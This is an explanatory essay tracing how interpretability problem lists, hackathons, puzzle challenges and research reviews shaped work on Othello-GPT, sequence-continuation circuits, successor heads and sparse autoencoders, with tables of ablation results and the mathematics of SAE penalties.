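Because later researchers shared one network, some of what they learned about Othello-GPT may be a result of how Li trained it. Nanda had warned that training with dropout made the network a poor stand-in for modern language models and encouraged backup circuits. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed, and gave self-repair, the compensation that McGrath and colleagues had found in language models, as one possible reason.

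It is much harder to show that the notebook mattered. Nobody recorded who opened it, and the 2023 paper with Lee links to a separate code repository. Lee worked with Nanda directly, and so did the trainees of 2024, which gave them a mentor as well as code. The question was also attractive for other reasons. Li's paper was already well known, and many people cared whether a language model can learn about the world from text alone. (Nanda himself thought that the experiment had settled only whether this is possible, and that Othello was a poor guide to how often it happens in real language models.)

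The other problems on the list don't suggest that code is enough to attract work either. The problem on linear regression came with code and attracted no recorded work, while the people who took up sorting and addition trained their own networks. Code probably matters more when the network takes more computation to train. A beginner can train a sorting network in minutes, but Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games. Without the weights, each newcomer would have had to train it again before asking Nanda's first question.

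## Weekend hackathons and puzzle models

People who take a problem from Nanda's list have no deadline, and nobody has to read the result. Hackathons and puzzle models also give newcomers a question and some code, but the task is short and someone judges the outcome. In a research hackathon, teams have a weekend to produce a report. In a puzzle model challenge, the author trains a small network on a task for entrants to work out, often keeping the rule secret.

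### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research, which runs weekend research events on AI safety, held its first interpretability hackathon on 11–13 November 2022, more than six weeks before Nanda's first post. Teams worked online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. The organisers prepared starter code, and Nanda gave a 90-minute introduction to EasyTransformer, the library he later renamed TransformerLens.

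According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, 147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted 25 projects. Participants rated one another's work on five criteria, giving 1,085 ratings in total. That is 217 complete reviews, or about 8.7 per project. Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart then chose the winners, and the organisers gave out $2,200 in prizes.

The feedback was specific enough to correct mistakes. Alex Foote, one of the winners, wrote a program to make it easier to see what a neuron responds to. It took a text that strongly activated the neuron, deleted words until only the part that mattered was left, then swapped in other likely words to see which ones changed the activation. Nanda liked the idea but pointed out that in a GPT-style model, a neuron's activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing later words cannot affect it.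 Someone who made the same mistake on a tracker problem might never have been told.

Another winning team tested ROME, which can both locate and edit a model's facts. After they changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". ROME's measure of side effects missed this, so the team proposed a stricter one. Team member Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier later published a paper on detecting failed edits, and Foote published one on interpreting neurons at scale. Kran co-authored both papers and Nanda co-authored Foote's, so two of the four winning projects probably grew into papers with the judges' help.

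A third team, Sato, Mukobi and Govil, studied the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. They found that backups appeared no matter how they ablated the original heads, and that the backups themselves had backups. Nanda judged this project only weeks before he published his problems on backup behaviour, so the hackathon may have had some influence on the list.

In a survey after the event, participants estimated their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. Only 28 people answered, and they did so soon after an exciting weekend, so the rise is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

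The next interpretability event, in January 2023, came three weeks after Nanda's list began to appear, and its page pointed entrants to the list for ideas. Teams of two to six had 48 hours and were given templates meant to keep them from spending the weekend looking up programming questions on Stack Overflow (Alignment Jam, 2023). The event drew 15 submissions. Entrants rated projects from one to five stars for relevance to safety, contribution to interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. None of the criteria directly covered whether an explanation was correct, though generality and reproducibility come close.

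One January entry reported a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes the word "an". Joseph Miller and Clement Neo published a post about such a neuron on 11 February, and Neo later worked with Quirke and Barez on addition. The starter code has changed since then. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) describes a project from a November 2024 event. The participants used a toolkit from the company Goodfire to read sparse autoencoder features and tried to use those features to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones.

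### The circuit for gendered pronouns

Problem 2.12, rated B, is to explain how a model chooses the right pronoun, as in "Lina is a great friend, isn't", which should continue with "she". The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* links this problem to a hackathon entry on a preliminary circuit in GPT-2 Small.

The task suits a weekend because it has the same convenient form as indirect object identification. The answer is one token, the natural wrong answer is "he", and a researcher can corrupt the prompt by replacing Lina with a man's name. Patching between the two versions shows the path that information about the name's gender takes to the final token. It doesn't show how the model identifies Lina as a woman's name. That is harder to find out, and a first report can reasonably stop at a list of the components involved.

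Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), most of them at the University of Amsterdam, studied a related question in the same model. They compared three ways of finding the components responsible for gender bias: causal mediation analysis, automated circuit discovery, and their own method, which masks parts of the network. They wanted to reduce the bias without damaging the model's general ability. The two questions may overlap, since a component that links "Lina" to "she" could also link "nurse" to "she", and removing it to reduce bias might make the model choose the wrong pronoun for Lina. The tracker's row doesn't list their paper.

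### Continuing a sequence: the weekend report

Problem 2.2, also rated B, is to explain how a model continues familiar sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week. The work on it certainly began with the list, since L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) quote the problem by number and cite Bailey's spreadsheet as their source in *One is 1*, a report from an Apart hackathon that July. The first author gives his name as Mikhail L and describes himself as an independent researcher.

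The weekend project also reused a lot of existing code. L and his co-authors turned Nanda's exploratory notebook into a template and ran it on digits, number words, months, days and letters. They adapted their code for studying individual heads from Wang and colleagues, for neurons from Miller and Neo's post, and for ablation from McDougall's ARENA course.

The researchers corrupted "1 2 3 4" by repeating the third number, giving "1 2 3 3", then patched in activations from the clean run. Head 9.1 restored 0.21 of the logit difference for digits, 0.30 for number words, 0.24 for months and 0.29 for days, while the next best head restored no more than 0.15. It also stood out for letters, though head 10.7 scored slightly higher. The researchers examined what 9.1 writes and found that it often turned a number into the next number or a later one. The MLP in the same layer mattered more, with patching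 scores of up to 0.6 against 0.2 for the attention layer.

They then kept only some of the 144 heads and replaced the rest with average outputs. The table gives the remaining logit difference. The ten heads are the ones with the highest patching scores on digits.

| Heads kept | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.62 | 3.42 | 6.83 |
| Ten heads | 3.02 | 3.03 | 6.03 |
| Head 9.1 only | 1.53 | 2.11 | 4.15 |
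| Random heads, average | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Ten heads appear to preserve 88% of the model's performance on number words and months, and 65% on digits. L and his co-authors warned against trusting these figures. They tested digits on sequences from 1 to 10 and computed the average activations used for the ablation from sequences between 11 and 20. Those sequences also go up by one, so the averages may still have carried the information that the ablation was supposed to remove. They also had very few sequences of number words and months to test.

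L and his co-authors left this section in because they thought the errors might help beginners. They also reported that they had found no complete circuit and had spent a lot of time trying, without success, to convert digits into number words by adding vectors. Head 10.7 attended to "Five" when the prompt ran "One is 1 … Five is" but not when "one" was in lower case, which they called a time-wasting red herring. After the hackathon, McDougall and colleagues published work showing that 10.7 suppresses words the model is about to copy, which might explain the oddity.

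### The paper that followed

The project continued at Apart as a full study. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) gave GPT-2 Small 4,608 prompts in which other words separated the members of a sequence. One prompt gives three people's birth months as February, March and April, then stops just before the fourth person's. The researchers corrupted a sequence by replacing its members at random, so that 1 2 3 might become 8 1 4. The corrupted prompts still contained numbers but no order, which addressed the main fault in the weekend's ablations.

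To find the circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing one component at a time, from the last layer to the first and back again. They kept a component only if removing it pushed the logit difference below 80% of its original value. The table shows how far performance fell when they removed individual heads from the finished circuits in GPT-2 Small.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
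|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token head in the indirect object circuit | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Attends to tokens of the same kind | 28% | 19% | – |
| 4.4 | Attends to neighbouring members of an ordered sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Passes this information to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Promotes the next member | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues separated the roles of heads 1.5 and 4.4 with a prompt in which the months were in order and the numerals were not. Head 1.5 linked numerals to numerals and months to months, while head 4.4 linked only the months.

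The weekend team noticed that head 7.11 behaved differently when words separated the numbers, but decided that the difference was not significant enough to analyse. On plain digits, they had given heads 7.11 and 4.4 slightly negative scores. The paper's prompts for GPT-2 Small all had words between the numbers, and both heads mattered. The results probably disagree partly because the prompts differed and partly because restoring one activation is a different test from removing it from a circuit.

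In Llama-2-7B, a model about 60 times larger, the researchers found three important heads. One of them, head 20.17, attends to the latest member of the sequence and promotes the next. Removing it from the circuits cut performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

They also removed whole sets of the circuits' heads and tested Llama-2-7B on other mathematical prompts. It then failed 92–100% of double-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20–33% when they removed random heads instead. Lan and colleagues took this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. The evidence is suggestive, but each full circuit had 80 to 100 components, and removing so many heads that handle numbers could ruin arithmetic even if the two tasks don't share an algorithm.

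### Successor heads

Another group found counterparts of head 9.1 in other models by a separate route. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, had found that two heads were mostly responsible for completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, extended this work to GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They don't mention Nanda's list, though they thank him for a discussion.

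They began with a definition that they could apply to any model. For a token *t*, they computed

scores = *W*U *W*OV MLP₀(*W*E *t*)

*W*E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, *W*OV describes what the head writes when it attends to that vector, and *W*U converts the output into a score for each word. If *t* is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sets, including numbers, days, months and letters. Numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the tokens in the paper's list, so a head that could only count might qualify. The researchers therefore also reported scores for each set.

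They then studied what one attention head in Pythia-1.4B reads. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP layer's outputs, they found ten features, one for each final digit, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. A linear probe trained on numerals to predict the final digit recovered similar directions, and it was also correct for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words.

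If the features mean what they seem to mean, swapping one for another should change the head's output. Replacing the "5" feature in "fifth" with the "7" feature made the head favour "eighth". Swaps to a higher digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but in only 53% for months. Swaps to a lower digit often failed because the head favours larger numbers. For example, swapping features to turn 35 into 33 produced 43 instead of 34. The features could not steer days or letters at all, so the account is incomplete.

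On 128 passages of ordinary text, succession accounted for 38% of the head's total contribution to lowering the loss. The head also helped the model complete acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points". These results are relevant to two neighbouring problems in the tracker, 2.3 on numbered lists and 2.4 on acronyms. An experiment in the paper's appendix indicates that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. The tracker lists no work on either problem.

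Lan and colleagues accept that 9.1 is a successor head but think it explains only part of the behaviour. Gould and colleagues measured what a head writes when given a single token, but a model that continues a sequence must first recognise the sequence and find its latest member. Lan and colleagues found that the right answer usually became the model's top prediction only after the MLP in layer 9, and that removing this MLP lowered performance by more than 90%. They suggest that 9.1 may only boost the answer or serve as a backup. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the MLP comes after the attention heads in its layer and may be building on what 9.1 writes.

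Gould and colleagues explain one component found in many models, and Lan and colleagues explain how it fits into a larger circuit in two models. The weekend report contributed to both papers, and Gould and colleagues cite it for similar heads in GPT-2 Small. The tracker's row for problem 2.2 links to the weekend report and the successor heads research but not to the paper by Lan and colleagues, which is the fullest result to come from the problem.

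### Stephen Casper's hidden rules

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published two trained networks and asked readers to recover the rules he had used to label their training data. He argued that researchers in the field had mostly explained tasks they had picked themselves, which made success too easy. Entrants could use any interpretability tool, but they had to submit the rule as a program and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. Casper and Nanda promised to donate $750 to charity for the first solution to each puzzle.

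One network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper had divided the images, regardless of digit, into two roughly equal groups using a nonlinear rule that he said would fit in one sentence. The network put 95.58% of the test images in the right group.

The other was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers between 0 and 113 and output 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the roughly 13,000 possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the rest correctly, getting about 175 wrong. He also published pictures of the correct labels and the network's labels, which show the mistakes near the curved parts of the boundary between 0s and 1s.

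Stefan Heimersheim, who wrote the January 2023 tutorial, and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles during an Alignment Jam weekend. They submitted an early version of their work on the image network, which Heimersheim then strengthened with two kinds of test. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the model still performs well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published the finished solution, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), on 9 May, about three months after Casper set the puzzle, and Casper confirmed that it was right.

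In the companion post on the transformer, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network assigns its labels but did not find Casper's rule. They argued that searching the network for the rule was hopeless because the network had never learned it, and they put an asterisk on their claim to have solved the puzzle.

Casper had a reservation about this solution too. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he noted that the solvers had not found the program but had made a strong case that finding it was impractical. He and Nanda still paid the full prize. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that they donated $1,500 to AI Safety Support at the solvers' request.

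Strictly speaking, the transformer puzzle remained unsolved, because Casper had asked for a program. But he had also asked entrants to find the program by studying the network, which is possible only if the network contains it. The position of the mistakes fits the solvers' view, since a network that filled in the gaps between its training examples would do well over most of the grid and go wrong where the boundary bends sharply. However, a network that had learned a rough version of the rule might make similar mistakes, so the pictures alone cannot show which of the two this network did.

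A reader of Casper's original post asked what use a network was if it followed the rule only imperfectly. Casper replied that the goal was to find the program behind the labels, not the labels themselves. He had made the puzzles awkward on purpose, because real networks don't usually learn a neat solution either.

Heimersheim was already an experienced researcher who had worked on circuits in other transformers, so his puzzles are better evidence about the methods than about newcomers.

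### Deadlines and answer keys

The November 2022 hackathon produced 25 reports in a weekend, while the tracker showed recorded work on only 29 problems by the start of 2025. This comparison favors hackathons, since handing in a report is easier than answering a listed question. *One is 1* counts as a completed entry even though it did not identify a complete circuit. Still, the deadline led the team to report its failures. Someone with the same results and no deadline could easily have kept working until they lost interest, leaving only a claim and its date in the tracker.

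People also skip some checks because of the deadline. L and his co-authors did not have time to work out which token positions each head used, so they left the surviving heads intact at every position. Lan and colleagues needed a new set of prompts and a different search procedure before they could describe a circuit with any confidence.

An answer key lets newcomers check their answers without asking an expert. Acelas built the three transformer puzzles in *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* to be checked this way because he thought many other ways to practise gave no clear sign of success. Entrants upload a labelling program or a file of model weights, and a website scores it against data they haven't seen.

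Automatic scoring checks only the output, though. For a puzzle with as few inputs as Casper's transformer, a program could score perfectly by looking up the correct label for each pair, without explaining how the model works. Casper also required an explanation, which a person had to judge.

An answer key also limits what a solver can discover, since the puzzle's author already knows the rule. But the author may not know how the network carries out the rule, or whether it does. Casper learned something new about his own network from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's work on the transformer, and he could not check that part of their answer against his key.

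Some puzzle authors now publish the task and ask only for the mechanism. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* supplies a notebook and a trained network, usually every month, for tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. These puzzles resemble Nanda's algorithmic problems but come with the network already trained. Other puzzles are harder. The trading firm Jane Street released the full weights of a network that outputs 0 for almost every input, and wrote in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* that it was not sure anyone could solve the puzzle.

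Researchers can also use a common test to compare methods instead of people. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted techniques for locating circuits and causal variables in language models, and the organisers scored them on the same benchmark. The ranking is new information even when researchers already understand the benchmark's tasks.

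## Apollo Research's list of project ideas

On 18 July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation separate from Apart, which runs the hackathons, published its own list of project ideas. The team had just finished several projects and, while deciding what to do next, had come up with more ideas than it had time for. Another reason was that Nanda's list, though very useful to people entering the field, was over a year and a half old, and many of its ideas no longer matched what some researchers saw as the frontier (Sharkey, 2024, *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas*).

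### What the list covers

The post contains 46 ideas in seven categories:

| Category | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary learning | 23 |
| Applied interpretability | 9 |
| Theoretical foundations | 6 |
| Intrinsic interpretability | 3 |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 |
| Understanding features by other methods | 1 |
| Engineering | 1 |
| **Total** | **46** |

Sparse dictionary learning is the general name for sparse autoencoders and their relatives. Five of the 23 ideas in that category are about transcoders, which use a sparse list of features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so they describe what the layer does instead of what it stores. At least seven ideas in other categories also depend on sparse dictionary learning, such as a plan to apply it to every layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image network. Intrinsic interpretability means designing networks to be easier to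 understand. Reinforcement learning, which had its own category in 2022, is absent.

The list gives the first name of whoever proposed each idea. Lee Sharkey proposed 18 on his own, Lucius Bushnaq 14, and Nix Goldowsky-Dill and Dan Braun five each. Stefan Heimersheim, who wrote the beginners' tutorial and worked on Casper's puzzles, proposed three, and Sharkey and Goldowsky-Dill share credit for one. Sharkey noted that most ideas had more than one supporter on the team, but that not everyone considered every idea a priority.

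### What an entry contains, and what it lacks

A typical entry has a title and a few sentences on why the question matters or how to begin. Some are a single line, while the AlexNet entry is detailed enough to give the shapes of the weight matrices. A few include a smaller version of the project or an email address.

The list has no difficulty ratings, notebooks or tutorials, all of which Nanda provided. It also has no sign-up sheet, so two people could start the same project without knowing it. Its projects aren't numbered either, which makes them slightly harder to cite, whereas L and his co-authors could credit Nanda's list by citing problem 2.2.

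The missing ratings matter most, because the ideas vary so much in difficulty. One of Bushnaq's concerns the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can change without hurting its performance. Roughly, if *V*(ε) is the volume of weight settings around a solution that raise the loss by less than ε, then for small ε

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. With two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², λ is 1. With *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴, which is flatter along one axis, it is 3/4. Bushnaq suggests using the loss's second derivatives to get a lower bound on λ in real networks, then checking how much the next term in the expansion improves it. In the flatter example, the second derivatives detect only one curved direction and give a bound of 1/2, and adding the fourth-order term gives the true 3/4. This is a reasonable project for someone who knows singular learning theory,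 the branch of statistics it comes from. A beginner would get no warning from the entry.

### An entry on sparse autoencoders: choosing the penalty

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder usually has two parts:

loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *k* Σ*i* *S*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the activation vector, *x*′ the rebuilt version, *a*ᵢ the activation of feature *i*, and *k* a constant that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty *S* discourages the use of many features. A common choice is *S*(*a*) = |*a*|, known as the L1 penalty. Bushnaq proposed deriving a better penalty from how strongly features actually activate.

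If an activation vector *x* is a sum of features plus Gaussian noise, and a feature has activation *a* with probability density *p*(*a*), then the most probable explanation of *x* minimises the loss above, with *S*(*a*) equal to −log *p*(*a*) up to constants. Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming a distribution for feature activations. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, *p* ∝ e^−|*a*|, and the penalty log(1 + *a*²) to a Cauchy distribution, *p* ∝ 1/(1 + *a*²).

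These assumptions differ a great deal for strong activations. In the Laplace case, an activation of 10 is about 8,100 times less likely than an activation of 1, but in the Cauchy case it is only about 50 times less likely. The L1 penalty increases by 1 whether an activation rises from 0 to 1 or from 10 to 11, while the logarithmic penalty increases by 0.69 for the first rise and only 0.19 for the second. If language models have features that are usually absent but occasionally very strong, an autoencoder trained with L1 will tend to understate their strength.

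Nobody knows the true distribution. Measuring it in an existing autoencoder would be circular, because the penalty used in training has already shaped the activations. Bushnaq separately proposed estimating how sparse a model's features should be without assuming that autoencoders find the right ones, and such an estimate would help here.

A commenter asked which distribution the penalty log(1 + |*a*|) assumes, and whether the argument requires features to activate independently. The reply covered only independence: without it, the penalty would no longer be a sum with one term per feature. (By the same rule as before, log(1 + |*a*|) corresponds to *p* ∝ 1/(1 + |*a*|)^*c*, where the constant *c* must be greater than 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1.)

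### An entry on a whole network: the first prediction

Sharkey proposed explaining everything a small transformer does when it has read only one word. Many models receive a special marker at the start of every text. Because the marker never changes and cannot attend to later tokens, its activations are the same in every run, and Sharkey suggested treating them as constants. At the next position, an attention head has only two places to look:

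head output = α · *v*(marker) + (1 − α) · *v*(token)

The vector *v*(marker) is fixed and the share of attention α depends only on the token, so every activation at that position is a function of a single token. In a model with GPT-2's vocabulary, a researcher could run all 50,000 or so possible inputs and record everything the network does. They could also count how often each token follows a given first token at the start of the training texts. These frequencies give the best possible prediction from the first token alone.

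The resulting table of inputs and outputs would not show how the network gets from one to the other. Sharkey wanted an account of this in terms of the sparse features in each layer. He expected the project to be relatively simple, and argued that if researchers could not explain this case, they had little hope with harder ones. He also thought the obstacles might show what would go wrong with longer texts.

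As a follow-up, he suggests explaining the network after two tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion pairs, too many to examine one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 4,000 would have 16 million, which is still manageable, so how far a beginner could get by running every input depends on the model.

### Nanda's notice

In the comments on *A List of 45 Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research*, Nanda confirmed that his own list was "SO out of date". A reader suggested putting a notice at the top of each of his posts, with a link to Apollo's list or whatever else he would now recommend, much as some old design documents for the Python programming language are labelled historical. Nanda agreed that a note seemed reasonable. He said he had been procrastinating on an updated version and had nothing he was confident enough to recommend instead, as he hadn't yet read Apollo's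 list closely.

The notice on his introductory post is dated 19 July 2024, the day after Apollo's list appeared. In it he withdrew his recommendation and pointed out that the sequence "doesn't at all discuss Sparse Autoencoders", which he considered "one of the more interesting areas around today". He hoped to write a second version one day, but did not name a replacement for newcomers to use in the meantime.

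Research priorities soon changed again. In March 2025, eight months after Apollo published its list, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Half the ideas on Apollo's list were in this area. Other groups continued the work, and a beginner could still learn from these projects, but anyone who chose one because it was at the frontier had little time to finish it before priorities shifted.

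### Features that point in opposite directions

One of Braun's questions, which got a partial answer in the comments, arises because a feature's activation in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative. Suppose a model stores how favourable a film review is as a single number along a direction *v*, with 2 for a warm review and −2 for a hostile one. An autoencoder feature pointing along *v* can represent the warm review but not the hostile one. The autoencoder needs a second feature along −*v*, and a researcher looking through its features might not notice that the two belong together.

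Braun's team had seen autoencoders learn opposite pairs like this when trained on dense clouds of random points, which have no sparse features to find. Such pairs could therefore mean that a model uses both ends of a direction, or that the autoencoder is imposing sparse features on data that has none. Braun asked whether such pairs occur in language models at all.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, a co-author of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replied that he had checked an autoencoder with 256,000 features trained on GPT-4. It was a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations for each token (256 in this case) and sets the rest to zero. Gao compared features by cosine similarity:

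cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. The table shows how many features had at least one near-opposite.

| Cosine similarity to another feature | Angle between them | Features | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.9 | More than 154° | 286 | 0.11% |
| Below −0.7 | More than 134° | 1,314 | 0.5% |

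If each of the 286 features has only one opposite, they form 143 pairs. These pairs are very unlikely to be accidental, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. This autoencoder therefore learned some opposite pairs, but they make up a tiny part of its features.

The answer is partial because Gao checked only one autoencoder and did not report what the paired features respond to, so the pairs might represent two ends of a scale or something else. The count would also miss a scale if the autoencoder had split each end among several features, none of them nearly opposite to another. A newcomer could take this further with the autoencoders that Gao's team released for open models. Finding the pairs takes one large matrix multiplication, and the useful work would be reading the texts that activate each feature in a pair.

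Gao also commented on two of Braun's questions about training. Researchers usually shuffle activations from many texts so that each training batch is varied, but some newer methods need whole passages and cannot do this. Gao was confident that training without shuffling would eventually reach the same result, but guessed that it would be much less efficient. Another commenter doubted that the loss of efficiency would be large, since a batch of 131,072 tokens still contains 2,048 separate passages of 64 tokens. Gao thought there was an 80% chance that it would be substantial. He argued that similar tokens add little information but take just as much compute to process, and that a batch with 64 copies of the same data is no more useful than a batch 64 times smaller. The commenter conceded that he might have underestimated how much information neighbouring tokens share, and suggested comparing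 the similarity of activations within and between texts. Neither reported running that test.

Gao answered Braun's other question by saying that initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder "helps tremendously". His team had already published evidence that it leaves far fewer features that never activate.

### What came of the ideas

Apollo kept no public record of who took up its ideas, so later work that mentions the list is the only way to trace them. The clearest case is the list's single engineering idea, a better version of TinyStories, which is a set of simple synthetic stories that researchers use to train very small language models. Braun, who credited the idea to Noa Nabeshima, said that the existing stories were formulaic and too few, and that they contained odd characters. The entry named two people to contact and offered help with computing costs.

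In May 2025, *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025) announced a replacement for TinyStories and cited Apollo's list on the need for one. The full account, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The dataset has 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese, and the researchers systematically varied the prompts to make the stories more diverse. They report that small models trained on it needed less data and were easier to interpret than models trained on TinyStories. Braun and Nabeshima co-authored the paper, so the project was a collaboration with the people behind the idea, not the work of an outsider who found it on the list.

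Researchers did work closely matching several other ideas, with no sign that the list prompted it. One commenter had already trained autoencoders on every layer of InceptionV1, an image network that Sharkey had mentioned as an alternative to AlexNet. Sharkey also proposed splitting an autoencoder into many smaller "experts" so that only some run on each input. Another group published a version of this idea within days, and Sharkey commented that he had not known about their work.

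SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, also resembles Braun's proposal for public benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin calls it the de facto standard but found two of its measures too unreliable to use. Anyone training autoencoders could see the need for such tests, so SAEBench is weak evidence of the list's influence. The circuit-tracer library of 2025, which does much of what Goldowsky-Dill wanted from transcoder tools, is weak evidence for the same reason.

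Sharkey and several colleagues later discussed open questions at much greater length in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review written with researchers from other institutions. Kunvar's table has the same title.

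## The 2025 multi-author review of open problems

In January 2025, six months after Apollo's list, Lee Sharkey and 28 co-authors published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of what researchers still could not do. A revised version appeared that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal. The review sets out the research directions that Sharkey and colleagues thought would most benefit the whole field, whereas Kunvar's table of the same name collects small questions that a beginner might answer.

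### Whose views the review contains

Apollo produced the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funded it and gave feedback at several stages. Its 29 authors came from nearly 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Tel Aviv University, and six were at Apollo. They include Nanda; Casper, who set the puzzles with hidden rules; Heimersheim, who worked on those puzzles with Hobbhahn; and Geva, who studied factual recall.

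All the authors helped write and edit parts of the text and commented on drafts. Sharkey managed the project and combined their views where necessary, and Bilal Chughtai, also of Apollo, did much of the final writing and drew the figures. According to a disclaimer in the first published version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the text is Apollo's synthesis of the authors' perspectives and does not necessarily reflect the views of any one author or employer. The contribution notes in the journal version omit this disclaimer.

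Readers cannot tell from the review who supported which problem, whereas Apollo's 2024 list gave the first name of whoever proposed each idea. The review describes no vote or ranking and mentions its contributors' disagreements only in passing. For example, Sharkey and colleagues treat feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder breaks one feature into several narrower ones, as a sign of trouble, then add that researchers dispute whether it is a problem at all. Nanda's name on the review is therefore no evidence that he would recommend a particular question in it to a newcomer.

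### Three parts and 220 questions

The review's three parts cover the field's methods and foundations, their possible uses, and "socio-technical" problems, which involve policy, society or the purpose of the research. An appendix to the journal version restates the problems as numbered questions, most with lettered sub-questions.

| Part | Numbered questions | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and foundations | 26 | 55 |
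| Applications | 26 | 96 |
| Socio-technical problems | 9 | 8 |
| **Total** | **61** | **159** |

The total of 220 is slightly too high because some questions overlap. For example, two of the sub-questions under sparse dictionary learning are whether sparsity is the correct proxy for interpretability and whether it is the best possible one.

### How to split a network into parts

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. They contrast it with starting from a human concept and searching for the component that represents it, as researchers did when they probed Othello-GPT for the board state. A probe can find only a concept someone thought to look for, so of the two approaches, only reverse engineering could reveal something unexpected.

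Splitting a network into parts is hard because single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may spread over several layers. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, look for important directions in the activations, but they cannot find more directions than the activation space has dimensions. If superposition is real, these methods must miss most of a network's features, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and related methods.

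In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues raise about eight objections to these methods. The easiest to measure is reconstruction error. Researchers replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and record how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. In GPT-2 Small, another group found that performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on task-specific data and by 40% with those trained on general text.

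Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they take more compute to train and eventually stop being useful as explanations. A dictionary with one entry for every activation vector in the data would score perfectly on accuracy and sparsity, since it could rebuild each vector exactly from a single entry. But it would explain nothing, because it would only be a list of the data.

Sparsity can also mislead in a less extreme way, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for animals and another for dogs, and a sentence about a dog activates both. The autoencoder can lower its penalty by adding the animal direction to the dog feature and keeping the animal feature off for dogs. It then rebuilds the same vector with one active feature instead of two. Somebody who inspects the animal feature will see cats and horses, label it "animals", and not notice that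 it stays off for dogs.

The results also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. One group found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text did. This weakens researchers' hope that the method would identify a network's fundamental units, because those units should not change with the choice of data.

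The most fundamental objection is that an autoencoder describes the network's activations, not the weights that do the computing. It might show that a "Monday" feature is active before a certain layer and a "Tuesday" feature after it, without showing how the layer turned one into the other.

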